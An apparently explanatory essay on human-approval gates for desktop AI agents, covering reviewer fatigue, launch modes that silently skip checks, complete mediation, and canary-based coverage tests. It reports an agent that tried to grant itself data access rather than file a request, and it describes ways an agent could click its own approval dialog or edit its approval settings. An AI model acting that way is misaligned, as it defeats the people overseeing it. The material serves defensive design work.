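The studies give very different break-even values. For Anthropic's testers, the table uses the early-session rate as a stand-in for a selective gate and compares it with the late-session rate and the overall average.

| Reviewers | Caught when asked often | Caught when asked less | Break-even *m* |
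|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 90% | 0.44 |
| Anthropic's testers, late in a session | 5% | 17% | 0.71 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall average | 13.6% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% of 18 requests' overreach | 53.9% with 10 requests | None |

The last row comes from another group in Yan's experiment. A model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants still blocked slightly less overreach than those who reviewed all 18 actions. The sessions took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to develop, and reviewing fewer actions may help little in a task that short.

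In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 coding actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer had to check only 64% of the actions. These results depend on the assumption that reviewers tire, which the simulation didn't test.

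An attacker could exploit this fatigue by making an agent request approval for many harmless actions before a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, an attack preceded by 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success when the gate required approval for about 88% of routine actions, and no chance when it required approval for about 26%.

A filter can refuse some suspicious actions itself instead of passing them to a person. Auto mode stopped 89% of dangerous commands this way. If it had instead sent the commands it flagged to Anthropic's testers, and they had refused 17% of them, together they would have stopped only about 15% of dangerous commands. But automatic refusal works only if the agent has another way to finish the task. A user who wants to submit an expense form needs the agent to press "Submit", so someone still has to approve that action.

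### Grouped requests and narrow grants

A harness can seek approval for every action with fewer requests, without relying on a filter. For the expense form, it could show all the planned entries in one request, along with the clicks, key presses and scrolls needed to fill them in. The user would approve the group, then answer a separate request for "Submit". The user would still see every planned action, but would answer two requests instead of 20.

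People may also read a grouped request more carefully. Hyrax cites Anthropic data in which Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but approve 97% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve the other requests by reflex. Users may instead reject plans more often because more of them need changing, or as a matter of taste.

A narrow session grant would let the agent click and type in the fields of this one form until the form is ready to submit. The harness would have to record which application and controls the grant covers, which Hermes Agent doesn't do. Unlike a capability manifest, the grant could come after the user has seen the form.

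Reducing the number of approval requests matters because people who find them unbearable may turn them off, and then even a strict gate doesn't protect them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because the user had chosen a mode that allows everything.

But grouping and grants protect users less than a strict gate does. A user who approves a group of entries hasn't seen whether each one will go into the right field. They can check the completed form before "Submit", unless the program saves each field immediately. A reviewer may also miss a harmful entry among the harmless ones in a long group, so they could catch less per request than with single actions.

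A session grant lets harmful actions within its scope run without review. In the formula, the share of harmful actions that do so has the same effect as *m*, the share a filter misses. For example, if the agent types a bank account number into a comment field the grant covers, the user isn't asked to approve it. But a malicious page can't change the grant's boundaries, just as it can't change limits set in advance.

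Users may need help choosing those boundaries. A third group in Yan's study set rules for four broad categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action.

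Yan suggests that the software could propose narrower rules based on earlier approvals. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to allow messages to that person but keep asking about new recipients. But users may not have carefully reviewed what they approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. If a user approved five messages without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would let the agent send the sixth without asking.

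## Gates that work in some launch modes and not in others

In some launch modes the approval request never appears, so the user has no chance to refuse. Even someone who approves requests without reading them has that chance. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before every click, tries it in the desktop app and sees a request each time. They then schedule the agent to file the weekly expense form at night. If the gate isn't active in scheduled jobs, the agent fills in the form and presses "Submit" without approval, even though the settings page still shows "ask every time".

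A gap like this can leave a large share of an agent's mutating operations without approval. If an agent performs 180 of them a week in the desktop app and 120 in scheduled jobs, a gate that holds every operation for approval in the app and none in the jobs covers 60% of them. Extending the list of actions that need approval wouldn't change that percentage.

### A gate that depends on its dialog

A launch mode can lose its gate without anyone deciding to remove it. An "ask" has to reach someone, so developers may run the whole check only in modes that can show a dialog. In other modes, the software carries out the action without the check.

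ConnectOnion, which makes software for building and running agents, found this defect in its own product. ConnectOnion's *No Dialog Is Not Approval* describes a headless run in which an agent was told to write a harmless test file outside its project folder. The run started in "Auto", a mode for routine unsupervised work, and had no browser or other channel through which anyone could approve the write. The agent wrote the file without asking. In O Chat, the company's chat interface, the gate classified the same operation as a write outside the workspace and blocked it.

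O Chat applied a "deny" rule to the file without asking the user. Denying requires no dialog, so the headless run could have applied the same rule, but it skipped the denials as well as the approval prompts.

The cause was an old shortcut. Auto's policy looks at where an action would take effect and what it would do, but it ran only if the agent was connected to a user interface, because its "ask" decisions were supposed to open a dialog. Without that connection, an older approval function simply returned, and the action went ahead. This was convenient for programmers who called the agent from their own code and didn't want a dialog to interrupt them, but running the agent with a single terminal command also bypassed the policy.

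In simplified form, the old logic was:

```text
if there is a user interface:
    decision = policy(action)
    if decision is "ask": decision = the user's answer
    if decision is "deny": stop
run the action
```

ConnectOnion moved the policy out of the condition:

```text
decision = policy(action)
if decision is "ask":
    if someone can answer: decision = the user's answer
    otherwise: decision = "deny"
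if decision is "deny": stop
run the action
```

The table shows the effect on each of the policy's three answers.

| Policy's answer | With a dialog | Headless, before the fix | Headless, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ask | The user decides | Runs | Refused |
| Deny | Refused | Runs | Refused |

For headless runs, the developers changed only "ask" and kept "allow" and "deny" as they were. Refusing every action would have made Auto useless, because the mode exists so that an agent can read files in the workspace, make reversible edits there and check its work while nobody is watching. An operator who wants an unattended agent to do more can explicitly choose a separate mode, "Full access", though even that mode can't rewrite protected control files.

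ConnectOnion also added regression tests, which developers run again after later changes to make sure a defect hasn't returned. They check that:

- a headless run in Auto can edit a file inside the workspace;
- it can't read or write outside the workspace, or use a tool the policy doesn't know;
- Full access still bypasses these limits if an operator has selected it.

The first test matters because a gate that refused everything would pass the second. A team that tested only refusals might release such a gate and discover the problem when users reported that their overnight jobs had stopped working.

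The fix suits an agent that works with files, because a path shows whether a file is inside the workspace. Clicks have no path, so a cautious policy would mostly return "ask", and a headless run would therefore refuse nearly all of them.

### Hermes Agent's unattended runs

The June code of Hermes Agent had a similar shortcut in its check for desktop actions, which let an action through if the tool had no approval dialog connected. The developers explained in a comment that "allow" was the default in that case and that another layer handled approvals for messaging services. They didn't mention scheduled jobs or single commands, so it's unclear from the code whether a second check held clicks for approval in those modes.

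The same function refused the action if the dialog failed with an error, but allowed it if there was no dialog at all.

According to *feat* (teknium1, 2026), the note to a code change merged on 19 April, scheduled jobs had silently approved all dangerous shell commands because no user was present. The change added a setting for these jobs that refuses such commands by default. The scheduler now sets a marker before each job starts, and the approval code checks for it. When a command is refused, the agent receives the same kind of response as when a user clicks "deny" and can continue with the rest of its work.

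The change covered only scheduled jobs. teknium1 notes that other sessions without a user, such as those started by a script, still approved dangerous commands automatically. The method has the same weakness as a list of risky actions, because a launch mode without a marker keeps the old behaviour. In May, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42906 · Nousresearch · Hermes-Agent* (2026) listed a missing authorisation check in Hermes's batch runner in versions up to 2026.4.16.

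By November, Nous Research had added settings for the other unattended modes. Its rule of refusing desktop actions that nobody can approve covered "any headless run". The table shows the defaults. A webhook is a message from another online service that starts a run.

| Launch mode | Setting | Default | When an action needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | `cron_mode` | Deny | Hermes refuses it |
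| Single command | `single_query_mode` | Deny | Hermes refuses it |
| Webhook | `unattended_mode` | Deny | Hermes refuses it at once |
| API server | `unattended_mode` | Deny | Hermes refuses it at once, unless the program that made the call can pass the request on to a person |

A harness shouldn't use launch mode alone to determine whether a user can approve an action, as the exception in the last row shows. A company may have built its own chat window on top of the API server, with a user present. Nous Research lets such a program receive the approval request and return the user's answer.

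Refusing at once also saves time. If Hermes waited the full 300 seconds for an answer that nobody could give, an agent that tried all 20 actions on the expense form would wait an hour and 40 minutes in total, and every action would still be refused.

A user can change each setting to "approve", and Hermes then allows everything in that launch mode except what its hard blocks forbid. Permanent approvals are easier to overlook. Even with the default settings, Hermes runs a dangerous shell command in an unattended run if the user has permanently approved that kind of command. It keeps permanent approvals for desktop actions in the same list, so they probably work the same way. A user who chose "always" for background clicks while watching the agent sort their mail may have allowed every background click in every later scheduled job.

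On request, Hermes searches the past 90 days for dangerous commands that the user approved and proposes permanent rules to allow the most frequent. In the documentation's example, the user approved stopping or restarting containers nine times, so Hermes proposes to allow that whole class of commands. It adds no rule until the user accepts, and it never proposes rules for some destructive classes, such as recursive deletions. But the user could see what the agent was doing when they gave those nine approvals, and an accepted rule also applies when the agent runs unattended at night.

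### Missing policy files in Cua Driver

A gate can also be absent because the software can't find its rules. Cua Driver reads its policy file from a location that the user gives in an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Cua's *Permission policies* described three cases in mid-July 2026, shortly after the feature appeared:

| Situation | July 2026 | October 2026 |
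|---|---|---|
| No location set | No policy, so every call passes this layer | The same |
| Location set, but no file there | A warning in the log, and every call passes | The driver doesn't start |
| File found, but the driver can't read its rules | The driver doesn't start | The driver doesn't start |

The middle row was the dangerous one. In July, if an administrator wrote a policy that forbade typing but mistyped the file's name in the settings, the driver ran without the policy, even though a spelling mistake inside the file would have stopped the driver. The agent could then type anywhere, and the only sign was a line in a log.

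By late October, Cua treated both mistakes alike. The driver won't start without the file, so the administrator notices the problem before the agent acts. Cua applies the same rule to its permission modes. If a user selects bounded mode but forgets to approve the manifest, the driver gives an error at start-up instead of running in the more permissive standard mode.

A driver that won't start is inconvenient, especially for an overnight job, but the administrator can see the failure in the morning. A job that ran without its policy may have produced normal reports, so the administrator would have no reason to check the log.

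The first row remains a weak point because the driver cannot detect that a policy is missing if nobody sets its location. This can happen when the launch mode changes. A variable set in a terminal window reaches programs started from that window, but usually not a service that the operating system starts at login. The driver might then run with the policy during the administrator's tests and without it every night. Cua's status command shows a hash, a short fingerprint, of each loaded policy, so the administrator can check the running process.

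### Clients that can't show a confirmation

In MCP, the client that shows the approval request and the server that carries out the action may come from different companies. The server can send the client a question for the user, which MCP calls elicitation, but some clients don't support this. When an older client lacks support, AutoControl only logs a warning.

Harness, a company that makes tools for building and releasing software, treats different operations differently. Its MCP server lets an agent create, update, delete and execute things in a customer's account. Each of these normally requires confirmation. According to Harness' *Approvals and safety*, as it stood in August 2026, the outcome depended on the client:

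| Operation | Cursor, VS Code with Copilot, MCP Inspector | Claude Desktop, Windsurf |
|---|---|---|
| Create, update or execute | The user confirms or declines | Runs without confirmation |
| Delete | The user confirms or declines | Refused |

The server thus failed closed for deletions and open for everything else. It makes sense to block deletions, but an "execute" operation may be just as hard to undo. If it releases a faulty program to customers, deleting the release won't help those who have already used it. An update can also destroy information by overwriting it.

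At the top of the same page, Harness states that the server asks before it changes anything and "stops the operation when it cannot get that confirmation". The later passage contradicts this for three of the four operations. Harness still published both statements in October, so the two versions do not document a fix or a change in the fallback. An administrator who read only the introduction would think that Claude Desktop users were safe.

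Harness confusingly describes its default threshold for automatic approval as "always prompt", even though three kinds of operation still go through when a client can't prompt. A company with such clients can block all changes by switching the server to read-only mode. For agents that are supposed to work alone, administrators can deliberately set a risk level below which operations run without confirmation. In the fallback for clients that can't prompt, however, the user's choice of chat program determines whether a person reviews the change.

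A desktop driver connected through MCP could have the same problem. If the driver relies on the client to show its approval requests, the same click may need approval in one client and run immediately in another. The driver could instead refuse every mutating operation from a client that doesn't support elicitation and tell the user why.

### Approval settings shared between sessions

A person may run several agents on the same computer at once. If the agents share one approval setting, a change that is reasonable for one also affects the others.

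In CoCo, an agent from the data company Snowflake, the approval mode applies to the whole machine. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, switching it in one chat changes it in every chat in every project. The least restrictive mode, "Bypass Approvals", approves every tool call. Snowflake considers this mode reasonable for a repetitive, well-understood job on an isolated copy of the code, and tells users to switch back as soon as the job is done. Until they do, an agent in another chat can also act without asking, even if that chat has access to customer data.

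Hermes users can turn approvals off in several ways, which reach differently far. The November documentation by Nous Research gives these limits:

| How the user turns approvals off | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Typing `/yolo` in a session | That session only, including after a restart |
| Starting Hermes with the `--yolo` option or the matching environment variable | All sessions of that Hermes process |
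| Setting the approval mode to "off" | Every chat and scheduled job in that user profile |

An earlier version of the documentation said that the command in the first row set an environment variable, which applies to the whole process. If one process served several chats, a user who typed the command in one chat could have turned off approvals in the others. Hermes now saves the choice with the session.

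The case in the last row can affect people who are tired of approval requests. Suppose a user sets the approval mode to "off" in the afternoon because they are watching the agent. Their scheduled 3 a.m. job then also runs without approvals, even though `cron_mode` is still set to "deny", because "off" takes priority. Typing `/yolo` would have limited the change to the current conversation.

The choice to turn approvals off can outlast the task. It persists in a messaging chat when Hermes restarts and in the desktop app when the user reopens the session. Hermes shows a red banner and a permanent note in the status bar to remind users at the computer that approvals are off. On messaging services, starting a new conversation turns approvals back on.

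Some safeguards remain when approvals are turned off. If an MCP server has a spending limit, Hermes still asks before a call that would exceed it, and refuses the call if no one can answer. Nous Research explains that the limit is a budget the user has set, not a safety prompt. A similar rule could protect other consequential actions, since a user might be happy to stop approving clicks in a text editor but still want the agent to ask before sending mail.

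Claude Code reduces the risk by allowing only one session on a machine to control the screen at a time. Anthropic described this lock in June 2026. If a session already has control, another session's attempt to take it fails with a message identifying the session that has it. Approvals for applications last only for one session, so a second agent can't use the first one's approval to click in the same mail program.

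### When nobody can answer

A gate that is active in every launch mode still needs a rule for approval requests when no one is there to answer. Products use several different rules, and the table shows what happens under each when an overnight job fills in the expense form, assuming no stored grants cover the job.

| Rule | Example | What happens to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse each action that needs approval | Hermes Agent | The agent can look at the form but can't fill it in |
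| Apply the usual policy and refuse only "ask" | ConnectOnion's rule, with a selective gate for clicks | The agent fills in the form, but can't submit it |
| End the run at the first request | Osaurus, default setting | The run ends when the agent tries to type |
| Wait for an answer | Snowflake's CoCo | The job stops until someone responds |
| Rely on a reviewed manifest | Cua Driver in bounded mode | The agent can submit the form if the manifest covers the program |
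| Withhold computer use | Claude Code | The agent never opens the form |

The first two rules use the same mechanism but differ in how many actions the policy sends to a person. Under the strict gate, every click is an "ask", so refusing all of them leaves the agent able only to take screenshots. This may be enough for a job that checks a dashboard each morning. A selective gate lets the agent do more, but its mistakes go unnoticed for longer. If it wrongly treats "Continue" as navigation at 3 a.m., no one is at the screen to notice that the click added a paid extra.

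According to its November 2026 documentation, Osaurus, an app that runs AI agents on a Mac, sorts actions into reading, navigating, editing and consequential ones, such as sending or buying. Its default policy requires approval for editing and consequential actions, and the requests appear in the chat window. If no chat window is open, an action that needs approval ends the run immediately.

With the default setting, the overnight agent could scroll and switch applications, but the run would end when it first tried to type in the form. In the "Trusted" setting, it could also type, and the run would end at "Submit". The user could then check the completed form in the morning before sending it, provided the program hadn't logged out or discarded the entries. In "Autonomous", the agent could submit the form too. But in every setting, Osaurus asks before using sensitive applications such as Terminal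 and password managers, so a run without a chat window would end when the agent reached one.

Ending the whole run is stricter than refusing one action. It stops the agent from looking for a way around the refusal, but also from finishing parts of the job that need no approval. For shell commands in scheduled jobs, Hermes refuses only the command and tells the agent to find an alternative. This is useful if the agent chose an unnecessarily risky command, but less useful if the result itself needs approval, since another route to it may not pass through the gate. For commands that the user has explicitly forbidden, Hermes instead tells the agent not to retry or rephrase them.

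Snowflake tells users to keep its default approvals for overnight tasks. It says a task may stall while waiting for approval, but considers this safer than automatic approval. To avoid the delay, users can run a new task once while they are present and approve the tools it needs. Later runs then continue without approval requests. In effect, the user builds a small manifest of approved tools by watching the task run. For a computer-use agent, though, one approval for the clicking tool would cover far more than the clicks the user saw in that first run.

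In every approval mode, CoCo asks before certain operations, including running code in a browser page and reading the clipboard. Snowflake requires this to prevent a malicious page from exploiting an approval the user gave for something harmless. An overnight task that needs one of these operations would presumably stall every time.

With a manifest, the user answers the approval question before the run, so the agent doesn't need to ask during it. Cua applies this to older manifests too. Those could list tools that required an approval request, and the current driver refuses those tools when it loads such a file. Nous Research says that a Hermes session fails at the start if its manifest is missing or unreadable, rather than falling back to a weaker mode. But a user who turns off approvals for a session also overrides its manifest.

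As of June 2026, Anthropic offered no computer use in Claude Code's non-interactive mode. This is more drastic than just refusing clicks, but several of the feature's other safeguards also work only if someone is there. The user gets a notification when Claude takes control of the screen, can press Escape to stop it, and can follow the session in the terminal window, which stays visible.

The restriction matters less when another tool can do the job, and a non-interactive session may still have some of the more precise tools that Claude tries before using the screen. It matters most for programs that can only be used through the screen.

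Sometimes a person is available, but not at the computer where the agent runs. In July 2026, OpenClaw published a design that would let an authorised user answer a request from its web interface, an app or a messaging service. The first answer would count. A request would be refused after a timeout or a restart, or if there was no route to a user. The design covered shell commands and plugin tools, so it wouldn't have added approvals for OpenClaw's individual clicks, but the same idea could work for them. The agent could fill in the expense form at night and, at eight, send the user's phone a request for approval to submit it.

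### The cost of refusing harmless actions

Failing closed also stops work that would have done no harm. Let *p* be the probability that an action needing approval is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through, and *L* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusal is cheaper on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose a harmful action takes ten hours to fix, and a refused harmless one takes the user ten minutes to do by hand the next morning. Refusing then loses less time on average than allowing if more than about one action in 61 is harmful. If the refused step was the first in a long job and the user loses two hours instead of ten minutes, the threshold rises to one in six.

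These invented figures could make failing open look reasonable for a category of actions that rarely goes wrong. It would be better for the policy to explicitly allow that category, with or without a dialog, so that the user can see and test the rule. An agent that allows an action only because no one is there to refuse it gives attackers a reason to target unattended runs, which would raise *p*.

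Tool labels cause many avoidable refusals. In June 2026, OpenAI described how Codex could ask for approval when a connected app's tool is labelled as having side effects. The later "writes" mode also asks about unlabelled tools. If a headless run turned every approval request into a denial, it would refuse an unlabelled search tool every time, even though searching changes nothing. The tool's author could fix this by labelling it, or a user who trusts the tool could allow it by name.

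A refusal is less disruptive if it tells the user what to do next. "Permission denied" in a log doesn't help someone decide whether to submit a form. A useful message would name the program, the button and the text already entered, and include a screenshot and a way to continue. A slide heading in UT Austin's *125 authorization boundaries slides* makes the same recommendation: "Fail closed—and make escalation useful".

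If the user approves the action hours later, the harness must also check that the action is still the same. In the lecture's example, a quiz for a student, the approval is valid for 15 minutes, can be used only once, and applies to one exact version of the request. Just before acting, the software checks that the file and recipient haven't changed and that no one has already published or attempted the quiz. If any of these checks fails, it stops and prepares a new request.

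An expense form that waits overnight needs similar checks. By morning, the program may have logged out, a colleague may have corrected an amount, or the user may have submitted the form themselves. Before acting on the approval, the harness should take a new screenshot and compare the form with the one the user approved. If they differ, the user needs to review the new version.

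## Where the check must sit and how to test its coverage

Developers can fix a missing gate one launch mode at a time, as Nous Research did for Hermes Agent, but they may overlook a mode, and the next release may add another. They can avoid much of this work by putting the check at a point that every action must pass, however the user started the agent.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

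*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection in computers shared by people with different rights. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since. A stored grant is a remembered result, and Hermes has this weakness because it can keep a deleted permanent grant active until Hermes restarts.

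Under complete mediation, the system evaluates every action, but the user doesn't have to approve each one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which the system evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which it blocks or changes one. A selective gate has to evaluate harmless clicks too, because it can't identify them as harmless without evaluating them. Limiting an agent to a list of applications also works only if the software checks every click against that list.

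Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described the mechanism for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer. His "reference monitor" compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. It must meet three requirements, which also apply to a desktop agent:

| Requirement | For a desktop agent | Example of a failure |
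|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every click, keystroke and drag passes the check, in every launch mode and over every connection | A headless run skips the check because it has no dialog |
| Protected from tampering | The agent can't answer its own requests or change the rules, grants or launch settings | The agent can edit the file that sets its approval mode |
| Small enough to verify | One short piece of code applies explicit rules | Each launch mode has its own version of the check |

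Anderson used the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, as an example of failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the check didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

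A language model that approves or rejects clicks can't meet the third requirement either, since no one can test its output on every possible screen. But developers can keep the code around it small enough to verify that the code calls the model before every click and blocks any click the model rejects, though not that the model's decisions are correct.

### Gates in the interface, the harness and the driver

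A developer can put the gate in the interface where the user answers requests, in the harness, or in the driver.

| Location | Information available to the gate | What the gate doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The conversation and the user's answer | Launch modes that don't use this interface |
| Harness | The proposed action, the task so far and often the control's label | Other programs that use the same driver |
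| Driver | The type of input and the target window | Other software that can send input or change files |

A gate in the driver covers the most actions but has the least information about the task. It can detect that a click is going to the mail program, but not that the user asked only for a summary. It therefore makes sense to enforce fixed limits in the driver and to request the user's approval through the harness, which has the context to make the request clear.

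In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) modelled what happens when a gate covers only one way of acting. They defined 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document or sending a message. An agent could carry out each through the screen, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server, which makes 60 routes. They calculated how many of 1,732 scenarios different designs would handle correctly.

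| Design | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on the screen only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy for all five interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| Zhu and Wang's full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The first figure overstates how well the screen guard works, because the request was permitted in 480 scenarios, and a gate that allowed everything would also have been right in those. The other 96 are the forbidden requests that came through the screen.

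The shared policy failed in 292 scenarios. In 96, the agent received approval for one route and used it on a different one. In 96 more, the situation changed between approval and action. In the remaining 100, the agent read confidential data and then sent it out, although each step was acceptable on its own. The full protocol issues a single-use ticket tied to the route, the action and the current state, and checks all three again just before the action takes effect.

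These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers generated. The researchers also designed the protocol for these same problems, tested a simulated system, and haven't released its code. The protocol needs a structured description of each form on the screen, which an ordinary click at a screen position doesn't provide.

Some developers place the check below the harness. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the system calls (requests to the operating system) that a coding agent's tools make. A language model judges whether each call is necessary and safe before the operating system carries it out. *Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent and monitors everything that passes in or out, so its coverage doesn't depend on which interface the agent uses.

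These monitors work better for agents that run commands than for agents that click. When an agent clicks "Send", the mail program, rather than one of the agent's own tools, makes the network request. A monitor would have to watch the mail program as well, and might have trouble telling this message from one the user wrote.

### Cua Driver's single check

A program can reach Cua Driver, which Hermes uses, through the command line, MCP, a software development kit (SDK), or a daemon (a background process). According to Cua's documentation from late October 2026, every call must pass the same authorization check before it can affect the desktop, whichever route it uses.

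The check is in the runtime, the part of the driver that holds the permissions and sessions. Depending on the connection, Cua puts the runtime in the developer's own program, the MCP process, or a daemon. On a Mac, the MCP process normally only forwards calls to a daemon. Cua's *Embedding* described in July a setup for companies that build the driver into their own apps. In that setup, the forwarding process never carries out operations itself, so it doesn't need a second copy of the rules.

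Each call has to pass these layers, and every layer can only narrow what the others allow:

1. fixed rules, including checks for calls aimed at the driver itself;
2. a built-in list of tools and their risks;
3. the administrator's policy;
4. the user's policy;
5. the permission mode;
6. the capability manifest, if there is one;
7. for a few protected operations, a grant given at launch or a decision by the program that embeds the driver.

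In standard mode, the driver checks every click but lets ordinary ones through without approval. A developer who wants a person to approve each click has to build that into the harness.

Cua documents several limits:

- Code that runs in the same process as the runtime can bypass its policies. This matters most when a developer loads the driver into their own program. Cua also offers a separate worker process.
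- The check doesn't protect against other code running under the same user account, including malware.
- Anyone who can set the driver's environment variables can choose its permission mode.
- Policies don't verify who is calling. A session label identifies a session for convenience and is not a credential.

The second limit matters for agents that also have a shell. Shell commands usually run under the user's account, so the driver's check can't contain them. The developer has to restrict the shell separately or run it in an isolated environment.

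### A second connection to the same driver

Hermes's approvals are part of its built-in computer-use tool, which passes approved actions to Cua Driver. Users can also register the driver directly with Hermes as an MCP server. Cua's *Hermes* warns that this direct connection offers many of the same operations without Hermes's wrapper, and advises users not to enable both by default. Nous Research describes the direct connection as an alternative for people who need the low-level interface.

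Suppose a user in manual mode has enabled both the built-in tool and the direct connection. If the agent clicks "Send" through the built-in tool, the user receives an approval request. If it uses the direct connection, the click goes to the driver, whose standard mode allows it. Unless Hermes has a separate rule for that MCP server, the message goes out without approval. The settings page would still correctly show that manual mode is on.

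The second connection may also belong to another agent. Cua's *Process model* explained in June that several programs can connect to one daemon and share the same screen, keyboard and pointer. Hermes can't hold a click that another agent sends to that daemon.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes three ways to ensure that actions go through a gate, from weakest to strongest. Developers can agree to send all tool calls through one function. They can add a program that searches the code for direct calls, though it may miss calls inside third-party software. Or they can use the operating system or network rules so that the tools can reach only the gate.

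The strongest setup for a desktop agent would let only the harness connect to the driver. An app can partly achieve this by starting a private daemon for its own use, but Cua doesn't promise protection from other programs under the same user account. Running the driver and harness under a separate account or in a virtual machine would create a firmer boundary. Anyone who needs a direct connection to diagnose problems can start a second driver with a policy that permits captures and refuses all input.

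### Keeping approval requests out of the agent's reach

An agent that controls the pointer may be able to click any button on the desktop, including "Allow" on its own approval request. The record would then show an approval that no person gave.

An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026), product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an agent that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to grant the access itself instead of filing the request.

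Vuppala recommends enforcing the rule in the application that holds the permission. The agent's connection can file a request and check existing access. After approval, a separate service makes the change, using credentials the agent never receives. Similarly, an expense program could let the agent's account save drafts but not submit them, which would prevent the agent from submitting the form however it reached the program.

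Few desktop programs offer such accounts, so designers also have to protect the approval request itself.

| Protection | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Hermes tells the model not to click permission dialogs | The model may misread the screen or disregard the instruction |
| Block on certain windows | Codex can't operate its own window | The block must include every window where a user can answer |
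| Separate screen | The agent works in a virtual machine and the user answers outside it | The agent must have no control over the outer desktop |
| Separate device | The user answers on a phone | The same approval account must not be open on the agent's desktop |
| Passkey or biometric check | The user touches a security key or scans their face | The user may confirm without reading |

The instruction to the model is useful because it prevents ordinary mistakes without burdening the user. But it relies on the software that the gate is supposed to control, so it can't meet Anderson's requirement that the check be tamperproof. The other methods still work if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

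NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026) explains that the company's NemoClaw software blocks an agent's connection to any unlisted address and shows the request in a separate terminal on the host. The user sees the address, the port and the program trying to connect. Hermes can also run the driver in an isolated environment with its own display, so the agent's clicks can't reach a dialog on the user's desktop.

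For riskier requests, Vuppala suggests a passkey or a biometric check that confirms a live person is present, because the agent can't produce either. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege. If access requires two keys and different people or programs hold them, one mistake or deception isn't enough to gain access. On the expense form, the agent could click, but the user would hold the passkey.

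A passkey shows that a person confirmed something, but not what they saw. Vuppala therefore wants the record to include what the system showed the user, and the approval to cover only the action shown. It makes more sense to require a passkey check for "Submit" than for all 20 actions on the form.

The agent must not be able to change its own settings either. It can't change Cua's permission mode during a run, but with access to a text editor it might alter a configuration file that takes effect at the next launch. The user or administrator should store policies, grants and start-up settings where the agent's account can't write to them, and leave the programs that change them off the agent's list of allowed applications.

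### A coverage table with 36 cells

A coverage table shows where a gate is missing. The hypothetical agent below has six mutating operations and six launch modes. Its developers enabled the gate in the terminal and the desktop app, where they test the agent themselves.

| Operation | Terminal | Desktop app | Messaging service | Scheduled job | Single command | API server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
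| Click | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Type | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Key | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drag | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Scroll | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Focus | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The gate covers 12 of the 36 cells. If the developers test all six operations only in the terminal and the desktop app, all 12 tests pass, and they may report that the gate works for every action. Normal use may not reveal the gap either. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people rarely notice an unwanted path because they don't normally try to use it.

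The percentage gives each cell equal weight, so it doesn't show how often the agent acts without a gate. If almost all its work happens in the desktop app, the gate covers far more than a third of its actions. The table is still useful because a scheduled job that rarely runs may be the one that submits payments.

A second connection to the driver doubles the table to 72 cells. If that connection is available in every launch mode and has no gate, coverage falls to 12 cells, or one sixth. Moving the check into the driver could cover all 72, provided both connections use that driver in every mode.

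Routes are easy to miss when drawing up such a table. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into the operating system Anima OS, originally claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the gate. After a recount in July, the developer withdrew the claim and reported that the gate covered 43 of 59 paths (73%).

Zhu and Wang recommend starting with lasting effects, such as a sent message or a deleted file, and working backwards to every route that can cause them. This may reveal a script or an API call that someone starting with the on-screen buttons would miss.

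### Testing each cell with a canary

A canary is a harmless test action whose effect is easy to detect. ConnectOnion used a test file. For a computer-use agent, the canary can act on a small program with a button that increases a counter, a text field, an item to drag, and similar controls for the other operations. The program should save its state where the tester can read it without going through the agent.

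1. Set up an isolated test account with no stored grants and no real data.
2. Start the agent in the launch mode under test, exactly as a user would. For a scheduled job, this means letting the scheduler start it.
3. Replace the model's answers with a fixed proposal, such as a click on the canary's button, so that the test doesn't depend on what the model decides to do.
4. Refuse the request, or leave it unanswered if the run is headless. Check that the canary hasn't changed and that the gate recorded a decision.
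5. Repeat the action with permission and check that the canary changes. In a headless run, use a rule that explicitly allows this one program.
6. Capture the canary's window without any grants, to check that read-only operations still run.

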